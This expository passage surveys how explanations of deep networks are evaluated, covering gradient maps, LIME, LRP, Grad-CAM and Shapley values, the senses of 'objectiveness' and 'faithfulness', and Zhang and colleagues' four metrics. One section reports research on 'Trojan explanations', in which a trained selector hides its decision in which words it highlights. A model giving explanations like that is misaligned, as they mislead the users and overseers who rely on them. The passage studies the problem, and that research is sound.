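# Whether explanations of deep networks can be trusted: what "objectiveness" means and how it is tested

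## What is an explanation of a network's decision, and how can it be wrong?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Given the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record, it returns a score for each possible label. An explanation method takes a trained network and one of its decisions and returns an account of what the decision was based on. Developers use these accounts to find faults in their networks. Doctors and others who act on a network's output use them to decide how far to rely on it. There is also a legal motive, since the European AI Act requires the people who deploy high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, *Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2026).

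An explanation can look convincing and still misdescribe the network. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) criticize some methods because they are designed to produce results that look reasonable to users instead of reflecting how the network processes information. They call the missing property "objectiveness", which still has no agreed definition.

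### Why the weights do not explain the decision

A linear model is readable because anyone can calculate how much each input feature contributed to the score. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. If a loan model has a weight of −0.2 on missed payments and an applicant has missed three, the missed payments lower the score by 0.6.

A deep network stacks many layers of such sums and puts a simple non-linear function between them. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. After a few layers, no single weight belongs to any one pixel, and the effect of changing a pixel depends on the values of all the others. Image networks already had more than 200 layers when Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) discussed in *Grad-CAM* why such models are hard to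 interpret.

Anyone who has all of a network's weights can recompute its decision exactly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) points out that one could "explain" any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions that produced it, but that this would be of no use to a human. An explanation has to be much smaller than the network, so it has to leave things out, and these omissions can mislead.

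High accuracy does not show how a network reaches its decisions. Camburu describes a hospital dataset on which neural networks predicted pneumonia deaths better than traditional methods did. In that data, patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster and more intensively. A network that learns this pattern scores well on the test data and ranks asthmatics as low-risk.

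### Attribution maps

Most explanation methods give each input feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Zhang and colleagues call the result an attribution map; others call it a saliency map, a heat map or importance scores. For an image, the map has the same shape as the image, and software usually overlays it in colour. Haufe and colleagues separate global attributions, which describe the model as a whole, from local ones, which apply to a single input and are the kind needed to explain one decision.

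A contribution has to be measured against something. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) apply the same idea to networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Most networks cannot run with a pixel missing, so the user has to choose an input, called the baseline, that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. Other authors use the average pixel value or draw replacement values from the training data. Each choice gives "absent" a different meaning and can change the map.

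Seven methods recur in the debate over whether explanations are right. The simplest is the gradient map, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Near a given image, a linear function approximates the network, and each pixel's weight is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. The map shows the size of each derivative, so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, to imitate how people read linear models.

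Both can miss a feature that affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Changing x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x is responsible for the whole increase. But the attribution to x is zero because the derivative at x = 2 is zero.

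Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input network, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. They also depend on the choice of baseline. A black pixel gets zero attribution against a black baseline, whatever its role in the decision.

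LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no derivatives or access to the network's weights. It cuts the image into patches, greys out random sets of them, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

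Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network's layers. Under the basic rule in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input. For example, a unit with a share of 0.6 that received inputs of 2 and 1 passes back 0.4 and 0.2. The shares in each layer add up to the same total.

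Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image-processing network, where grids of activity show where patterns occur in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add the weighted grids, and set negative values to zero. This produces a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used, which they stretch over the picture.

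*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the network's average output and reveals the feature values one at a time. It credits each feature with the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features.

These procedures compute different quantities. A derivative measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, while a LIME coefficient estimates the effect of removing whole patches. Two maps of the same decision can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Bach and colleagues also point out that a decomposition whose terms add up to the classifier's score is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. They give a bad example that divides the score of a simple linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each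 term. The shares add up to the score, but they can never show an input counting against the decision.

Explanations can take forms other than attribution maps. Some researchers look inside the network for learned features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, or for circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out one step of the computation. Others train a network to write out its reasons in ordinary sentences. Camburu collected about 570,000 human-written explanations for training such models on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one, the writer explains roughly that a woman is a person and that walking in the park means being in the park. Camburu also found that a model trained on them could produce explanations that contradicted each other. When that happens, either the explanations misdescribe how the model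 decides or the model decides badly, and the explanations alone are not enough to tell which.

### The Shapley value

The quantity behind SHAP needs a closer look, because many later arguments use it as a yardstick. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. For a network the players are the input features and the payoff is the output. Write F for the set of all features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present and the baseline stands in for the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

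$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. If the features are added to the baseline one at a time, the formula gives the change in the output when feature i is added, averaged over every order.

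A network with two features might output 0.1 with neither feature present, 0.5 with feature 1 alone, 0.3 with feature 2 alone and 0.9 with both. The features can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.3. They sum to 0.8, which is the full output minus the output at the baseline. On their own, the two features would add 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.6 in all. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. A reader given only 0.5 and 0.3 could not tell that the features work together.

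Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for most real inputs because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore give several approximations, including LIME's regression with different sample weights. In practice, these approximations often assume that the features are statistically independent. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the mixtures of input and baseline on which the calculation runs the network may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers disagree about whether even exact Shapley values are the correct attributions.

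### Three questions that are easy to mix up

Someone shown a prediction and a map explaining it can ask whether the prediction is correct, whether the explanation is accurate about the network, and whether the explanation is persuasive. Any combination of answers is possible.

Most authors use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation represents the network's behaviour. Camburu warns against confusing this with giving a good argument for the answer, since an explanation could give a good argument that the network never used. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

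Haufe and colleagues mention a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied in 2019, where a watermark in the images gave a classifier a shortcut to the label. A simplified version separates the three questions. Suppose most of the horse pictures in a training set came from one photographer, who stamped a watermark in the corner, and the network learned to answer "horse" whenever the watermark is there. Given a new picture of a horse by the same photographer, the network correctly answers "horse". One explanation method returns a map with a bright spot only on the corner, while another returns a neat outline of the horse.

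A viewer who knows what horses look like will prefer the map that outlines the horse, because it matches the reason a person would give. That explanation is false, since this network would have labeled a watermarked picture of an empty field "horse" too. The map with the bright corner is faithful, although it looks like a malfunction of the explanation method. A viewer who judges by appearance will therefore choose the wrong map and keep relying on a network that will fail as soon as the watermark is gone.

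Experts can also misjudge explanations. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who would likely trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on the same patch of tissue the radiologist had picked out. But a network may also use statistical patterns that no human yet knows about, and an expert may then reject a correct explanation.

Trust and trustworthiness differ in the same way. Trust is the user's attitude, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave sensibly once in use. One of their examples shows why a good test score isn't enough to establish that a model can be trusted. They trained a text classifier (a support vector machine, not a deep network) to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it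 scored 94.0% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On a new set of web pages, split evenly between the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A useful explanation should lower trust where trust is undeserved, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad model. They trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing the same ten pictures with explanations that marked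 the snow. The number who named snow as a feature the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. The effect was clear, but all the explanations the students saw correctly pointed to the snow. The experiment therefore shows that a true explanation can persuade people, but not whether a false one would have persuaded these students just as well.

### No answer key

Ribeiro and colleagues could recognise a good explanation in the husky experiment because they had planted the fault themselves. With an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. People can check whether a network labels photographs correctly by comparing its answers with labels they have supplied. They can't supply correct explanations in the same way, because those are facts about the network, which nobody understands. Zhang and colleagues treat this lack of known correct explanations as the core problem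 of evaluation, and Haufe and colleagues make the same point about every test on real data.

Suppose a map highlights the corner of a picture, and no one knows of a watermark there. Either the network relies on something odd or the explanation method has gone wrong. One can alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls, but it may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated these possibilities, so they turned to axioms instead.

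Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read directly, so the correct answers were known. Each model used at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is evidence in LIME's favour, but it comes from the models that least need explaining. Haufe and colleagues add that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME should highlight, so importance is in effect defined as whatever LIME computes.

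Even a complete understanding of the model may not yield a single right explanation. Camburu imagines a program that rates film reviews by a fixed rule: 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", otherwise 0. Given "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. One explanation is that only "nice" mattered, since it alone produces the 0.7. Another uses Shapley values, which give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because without "nice" the program would still have returned 0.6 for "good". Camburu considers both explanations valid. Anyone can read her four-line program and see what each explanation leaves out, but a deep network has no such short rule, so someone given two conflicting explanations of its decision has no correct one to compare them with.

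## What does "objectiveness" mean, and why is there no standard definition?

Zhang and colleagues contrast "objectiveness" with merely looking reasonable, but they use the word inconsistently. Their abstract presents four criteria for evaluating the objectiveness of explanation methods, so the word covers all four. In the body of the paper, objectiveness is only one of the four, alongside completeness (how much of the network's internal response the map accounts for), robustness (how little the map changes when part of the picture is covered) and commonness (how closely maps from different methods resemble each other).

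The difference matters because, according to Zhang and colleagues, many methods trade objectiveness against completeness. A method can report accurate attributions for the conspicuous regions of a picture, or it can focus more on the inconspicuous ones and explain more of what the network responded to. These are separate virtues under the narrow meaning but both parts of objectiveness under the broad one, and nobody has said how much each part counts.

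The narrow meaning is also numerical. If one pixel has twice the attribution of another, Zhang and colleagues expect it to contribute twice as much to the prediction. They take the Shapley value as the true contribution and allow any overall scale, because many methods compute only relative values. In Camburu's film-review program, the Shapley values were 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", so a map with the values 8 and 6 meets the requirement. A map with 8 and 2 ranks the words correctly but fails because the ratio is wrong. A map that gives all the credit to "nice" also fails. Camburu considered that last explanation valid too, but this definition excludes it by stipulation.

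Zhang and colleagues also call their metrics "more objective" than earlier, qualitative criteria because they are quantitative. Here "objective" describes how an explanation is measured, so a bad explanation can be measured objectively and get a low score.

### Four meanings of the word

Philosophers of science have similar trouble defining "objectivity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarizes Heather Douglas's view that the concept is "irreducibly complex". In her view, it has several senses, which concern how people interact with the world, how individuals reason and the social processes of science. These senses can support each other but have no common core.

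"Objective" has at least four meanings that matter for explanations. An objective explanation may be one that is true of the network, one that comes out the same whoever produces it or looks at it, one that comes out the same whichever method produces it, or one whose quality can be measured without relying on human judgement. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another.

Truth about the network corresponds to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls faithfulness to facts. In this sense, a claim is objective only if it correctly describes some aspect of the world. For the network that relied on a photographer's watermark, the map with the bright corner is objective, but the neat outline of the horse is not.

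Independence from the person is easier to achieve. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal of replacing individual discretion with a fixed routine, much as a camera replaces a draughtsman. Attribution methods mostly meet this ideal, because two people who run the same program with the same settings on the same network get the same map, except with methods such as LIME that draw random samples. But a program that traced the outlines in a photograph without using the network would meet it too. This is a realistic worry, since Haufe and colleagues note that explanations of image networks often resemble the output of simple edge detectors. People also still have to choose the settings. Many methods come in several variants, and Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers often fail to justify or document their choice.

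Agreement among viewers is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because viewers share expectations. In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Holmberg (2022) asked ten participants to pick the methods they found most useful for understanding a network's predictions. All the maps used the same green overlay so that they could be compared. For pictures of animals, two variants of Grad-CAM received 73% of the choices and integrated gradients received 7%. Participants described the Grad-CAM maps as closest to how a human would approach the task. This makes the maps plausible, but it is no evidence that the network approached the task as a human would.

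Independence from the method is more demanding. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that an explanation should be trusted only if different methods with the same goal explain the same decision in the same way. Such agreement is evidence for the explanation because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. The argument fails when the methods share a weakness. For example, gradient maps and gradient times input agree exactly on Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input network, but both wrongly give its only input no credit.

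Schuster and Boge therefore want each method tested on its own before anyone relies on its agreement with other methods. The method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. They concede that this consistency does not ensure that its explanations are correct.

Early thermometry shows how agreement can help researchers choose an instrument when they have no correct reading to check it against. A thermometer converts the length of a column of fluid into a temperature, and testing that conversion would have required a thermometer already known to be right. Mercury, air and water gave different readings between 0°C and 100°C. In Hasok Chang's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, researchers chose air because air thermometers agreed best with each other. This gave them a reliable instrument, though not necessarily an accurate one, and they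 had to assume that temperature has a single value. It may be false to assume that a score has a single explanation. If Camburu is right that her program has two valid explanations for one score, two methods could disagree about it without either being wrong.

The remaining meaning of "objectiveness" is measurement without human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that people cannot judge whether an explanation is true of a model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what people think the model should do.

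A numerical score can break this rule without looking subjective. Suppose a researcher outlines the horse in each picture and has a computer calculate the percentage of a map's bright pixels that fall inside the outline. The calculation is exact and repeatable, but the outlines reflect the researcher's expectation that the network relies on the horse. For the network that relies on the watermark, the false map of the horse scores close to 100% and the true map of the corner scores zero.

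Inkeri Koskinen proposes a narrower use of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people worry about objectivity when an error might come from human failings such as bias or illusion. If equipment malfunctions, they just discard the result. Zhang and colleagues' complaint about the pursuit of maps that satisfy human users fits this usage, but their numerical requirement does not, because any departure from the Shapley value counts against a map, whether it comes from a designer's taste or a crude approximation. Ian Hacking would stop talking about objectivity altogether and ask whether scientists have controlled particular sources of error.

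### Faithfulness and its rivals

Most writers on explanations use "faithfulness" instead, but Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the field and found no consistent formal definition of that term either. They also list other names for roughly the same property, including accountability, trustworthiness, descriptive accuracy, transparency and fidelity. Writers usually describe faithfulness in terms of the model's "true reasoning process", but Jacovi and Goldberg ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them.

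Without a standard definition, what researchers mean by faithfulness can be inferred from the assumptions behind their tests. Some tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A researcher can then refute a method by finding two models that always agree but receive different explanations. Other tests rest on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a method fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical cases. Tests that delete highlighted words rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently.

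Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them, and counterexamples are easy to find. A network that detects horses and one that detects watermarks make the same predictions on any set of photographs where horses and watermarks always occur together. Features don't always contribute independently either. In the two-feature network used earlier to illustrate the Shapley value, a quarter of the rise in the output appeared only when both features were present.

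Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property of explanation methods. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Anyone looking for a counterexample to a method can therefore expect to find one. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or group of inputs. How to measure the degree of faithfulness is a problem they leave open.

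"Fidelity" is sometimes a synonym for faithfulness, but it also has a narrower meaning. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. This is easy to measure, but an explanation can have high fidelity and still misdescribe how the network decides. For example, if a network identifies horses by a watermark, and only the horse photographs carry one, the rule "horse if the animal has a mane and hooves" might match all of the network's answers. Its fidelity would be 100%, even though it doesn't mention the watermark.

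*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides fidelity into soundness and completeness, following Kulesza and colleagues. An explanation is sound if it is true to the model. It is complete if it describes the model's whole behaviour, so that a reader could compute the output for a given input.

Other authors mean different things by "completeness". Gilpin and colleagues use it for everything that Markus and colleagues call fidelity. Sundararajan and colleagues use it when attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' version, about the network's internal response, is different again. Camburu's program shows how far these meanings diverge. One could explain its score of 0.7 for "The movie was good, it was actually nice" in several ways:

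| Explanation | Do the attributions add up to 0.7? | Can a reader compute scores for other reviews? | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to "nice" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.4 to "nice", 0.3 to "good" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.7 to "movie" | Yes | No | No |
| The program's full list of rules | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

An explanation that gives all the credit to "movie" is complete in Sundararajan and colleagues' sense, even though none of the program's rules uses that word. Only the full list of rules is complete in the sense Markus and colleagues adopt.

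Markus and colleagues hold that a model simple enough to understand directly has fidelity by design, because the model is its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives each word a weight. Some researchers took these weights as built-in explanations, but later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

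### Faithful but misleading

An explanation can meet an accepted definition of faithfulness and still mislead its readers, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They study systems in which one network, the selector, highlights some of the words in a text, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers accept the highlights as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

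But training could produce a selector that works out the answer itself and encodes it in its choice of which words to highlight. For example, it might highlight words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. A user would think the highlighted words led to the decision, when only their position mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

To test whether real systems allow such a code, they trained another classifier to predict each system's decision from the pattern of highlights, without the words. On one set of film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier scored 69% for one system and 54% for another, so the patterns carried some information about the decision. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this doesn't prove that the predictors used that information, but the accepted definition doesn't rule it out.

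Trojan explanations also show why an explanation can't be entirely independent of its viewers. A set of highlights or a grid of numbers is neither true nor false until someone specifies what it means. The coded highlights are true if they mean "the predictor received only these words", but false if they mean "the content of these words led to the decision". Jacovi and Goldberg want the definition to account for what people take an explanation to mean. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) say that the setting in which people use an explanation should help fill in what the definition leaves open.

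### Why there is no standard

Some official guidance exists, but Haufe and colleagues find it too abstract to provide concrete rules for a particular use. They mention a pre-standard on explainability from the German Institute for Standardization, and assessment guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

Laws can also require faithful explanations without defining a test for them. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must state the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. But they also show that three published measures of faithfulness can disagree with one another about which of two explanations is more faithful, so whether a lender's stated reasons count as faithful may depend on the measure it chooses.

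One obstacle to a standard is that researchers have no known correct explanations of a deep network to compare against. To get them, they would need a method they already trusted. The sociologist Harry Collins described the same circle among physicists who tried to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. To tell whether a result was correct, the physicists had to know that the detector worked, but they could not know that without knowing the correct result.

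Collins thought that social factors, such as the interests of the scientific community, eventually break such circles. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, replied that scientists can break them with reasoned checks such as calibration. Calibrating an explanation method means testing it on simple, readable models, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME. Such a test does not establish whether the method is accurate on deep networks.

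A standard for correct explanations would also have to specify the question being answered, because people want explanations for different purposes. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A physician may want to make sure that a clinical model does not rely on biologically irrelevant features, while a developer may want to find every feature the model uses so that the rest can be removed.

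These purposes can require opposite answers. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use the patient's age to adjust the reading. The developer needs an explanation that marks age as important, but the same explanation would mislead a physician who took it to mean that age is related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues therefore expect several notions of correctness, each tied to a use.

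Developers could at least say which question their own method answers, but many start with an algorithm and look for uses afterwards. Haufe and colleagues complain that LIME's algorithm itself defines importance, and their complaint therefore also applies to various other popular methods. The same habit affects comparisons between methods. Schuster and Boge quote a complaint that researchers define the property they optimized their own method for and then judge other methods by it, even those built for something else. According to the complaint, this turns benchmarks into "advertisement space".

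Defining the problem first can reveal that it is harder than it looked. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on finding the smallest changes a person could make to get a different decision, for example from a bank's loan model. Once they had defined this task precisely, Karimi and colleagues showed that solving it generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations among the inputs, which observational data alone cannot provide.

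## How can objectiveness be measured without knowing the right answer?

Researchers who don't have the correct explanation of a decision can still test for properties that a correct explanation ought to have. Zhang and colleagues designed four such tests, for objectiveness in the narrow sense, completeness, robustness and commonness. Each test produces a score for an explanation method, and lower scores are better. No one has to supply the right answer, so the tests work on ordinary networks and pictures.

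They tried the tests on nine explanation methods. Five are the gradient map, gradient times input, LIME, LRP and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map with a different rule for passing derivatives back through the ReLUs. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing credit backwards through the network, much as LRP does. CAM resembles Grad-CAM but works only on networks with particular final layers. The ninth method, by Fong and Vedaldi, trains a mask over the picture to find the regions that matter to the prediction.

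The decisions came from ten image classifiers. LeNet, a small network design from 1998, and four ResNets with 20 to 56 layers were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were trained on objects cropped from photographs in the Pascal VOC 2012 collection. All ten are small by present standards, so the rankings may not carry over to much larger networks or to language models.

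### Bias against sampled Shapley values

The metric for narrow objectiveness compares a method's map with the Shapley values. Zhang and colleagues use the average pixel value as the baseline and estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which the pixels can be added. With limited samples, the estimate for any single pixel is noisy.

Zhang and colleagues get around the noise by comparing averages over a set of pixels, S. They fill S with the pixels that a method ranks highest, or with those it ranks lowest, because they expect the largest errors there. The bias of the method is

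$$M_{\text{pixel}} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\left|\frac{\sum_{i\in S}A_i^{\text{shap}}}{\lVert A^{\text{shap}}\rVert}-\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{\lVert a\rVert}\right|\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the method's attribution for pixel i, and $A_i^{\text{shap}}$ is the sampled Shapley value. The double bars denote the length of a map, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Dividing by the length removes the overall scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten does not change the result. The $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages the result over images.

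The two-feature network from the background section had Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose a method gives the features 0.9 and 0.1, and S contains only feature 1, which the method ranks highest. The true map has length √(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.583, so feature 1's normalised value is 0.5/0.583 ≈ 0.857. The method's map has length of about 0.906, so its normalised value for feature 1 is 0.9/0.906 ≈ 0.994. The bias is the difference, about 0.14. If S contains only feature 2, which the method ranks lowest, the bias is about 0.40, because the method greatly undervalues that feature.

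The averaging saves a great deal of computation. Let σ² be the variance of a pixel's contribution from one random order to the next. After m samples, the estimate for one pixel has a variance of σ²/m. If the errors of different pixels are uncorrelated and equally large, the errors in a sum over S have a total variance of |S|σ²/m. Dividing the sum by |S| divides its variance by |S|², so

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^{\text{shap}}\right)=\frac{|S|}{|S|^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m|S|}$$

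The variance therefore falls by a factor of |S|. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102 pixels. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of these pictures. They would have needed about 102,000 samples to estimate a single pixel as precisely as they estimated the average of those 102.

This argument covers the sums over S but not the length of the sampled map, which also appears in the formula. The length is calculated from squared values, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel as they do in a sum. In the two-feature network, for example, sampling only the order in which feature 2 comes first gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is correct, at 0.4, but the length of the map is 0.63 instead of 0.58. A method that reported the true values would then get a bias of about 0.05 with both features in S. Sampling noise in the map can therefore look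 like bias in the method, and the risk is greater on Pascal VOC, where Zhang and colleagues drew only 100 samples per picture.

LRP had the lowest bias overall on LeNet, AlexNet and the two VGG networks. Zhang and colleagues tested ten versions of S on each network (the top and bottom 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels), and LRP had the lowest bias for nine of the ten on each VGG network, seven on AlexNet and six on LeNet. They did not run LRP on the ResNets because they knew of no propagation rules for some of the ResNets' structures. Gradient times input and guided backpropagation generally did best on those networks.

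Even the best scores showed substantial error. On a map of length 1 with 1,024 pixels, the typical (root-mean-square) attribution is 1/32, or about 0.031. LRP's bias over the top 10% of pixels on LeNet was 0.042, so the error in the average was larger than a typical pixel's attribution. Some of that error may come from the sampling.

### Unexplained features

To measure completeness, Zhang and colleagues remove the pixels that the map treats as unimportant and see whether the network's internal response changes. They start with the pixels whose attributions are closest to zero and continue until these pixels account for 5% of the map's total attribution, counting negative values as positive. On average this takes about 30% of the pixels. They paint the pixels over with the average pixel value, run the network again and compare the activity in its last convolutional layer:

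$$M_{\text{feature}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\left[\lVert\tilde f_I-f_I\rVert\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{I'}\left[\lVert f_{I'}-\mathbb{E}_{I''}[f_{I''}]\rVert\right]}$$

The numerator is the average distance between the activity for the altered picture, $\tilde f_I$, and for the original, $f_I$. The denominator is the typical distance between the activity for one picture and the average over all pictures. The score is 0 if removing the pixels didn't change the activity, and 1 if it changed the activity by as much as a typical picture's activity differs from the average.

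LIME had the lowest, and therefore best, score on nine of the ten networks. It scored 0.54 on LeNet but between 0.89 and 1.16 on the other nine, and most other methods did worse. Painting over pixels that supposedly carried only 5% of the attribution made a very large difference. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy maps, in which the low-ranked pixels are scattered all over the picture, so painting them over destroys the context everywhere. That would also help explain why LIME did best, since it gives every pixel in a patch the same value and so whole patches are removed. But if so, the metric partly measures how badly a network copes with speckled pictures, and a map could be right about which pixels mattered in the original picture and still score badly.

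They also report that the conclusions hardly depend on the 5% threshold. At 10%, however, LIME leads on only seven networks. The gradient map leads on VGG-19, and guided backpropagation leads on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

The same share of attribution can cover very different numbers of pixels in different maps. If a map concentrates 95% of its attribution on a tenth of the picture, the metric removes the other nine-tenths. If a map gives every pixel the same value, the metric removes only 5% of the picture, so the map might score very well although it explains nothing. The metric also compares activity that the network uses for all classes, whereas an attribution map explains the score for one class. In a picture of a horse and a rider, a correct map for "horse" may give the rider no attribution, but removing the rider would still change the network's activity and count against the map.

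### Robustness and agreement

For robustness, Zhang and colleagues cover the left, right, top or bottom half of a picture and compute a new map for the same class. They then compare the two maps on the half that is still visible:

$$M_{\text{non-robust}}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in\text{visible}}(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}\right]$$

The new map is $\hat a$. A score of 0 means covering the other half did not change the map, and a score of 1 means the change was as large as the whole original map.

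LIME was the least robust method on every network. On LeNet it scored 6.80, compared with 0.47 for both guided backpropagation and the learned mask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that covering half the picture changes how LIME cuts it into patches. Guided backpropagation had the lowest score on the other nine networks.

It isn't clear that a correct map should be robust in this sense. If a network recognises horses by a watermark in the right-hand corner, covering the right half removes its evidence, and it may start to rely on something on the left, in which case a correct map would have to change. A program that traced outlines without using the network would produce nearly the same map and get an excellent score. Zhang and colleagues accept that covering half a picture destroys context and affects the attributions to some extent, but their metric cannot distinguish a justified change from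 an unjustified one.

Commonness, which they also call mutual verification, is the distance between the maps that two methods, α and β, produce for the same decision:

$$M_{\text{mutual}}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left\lVert\frac{a_\alpha}{\lVert a_\alpha\rVert}-\frac{a_\beta}{\lVert a_\beta\rVert}\right\rVert\right]$$

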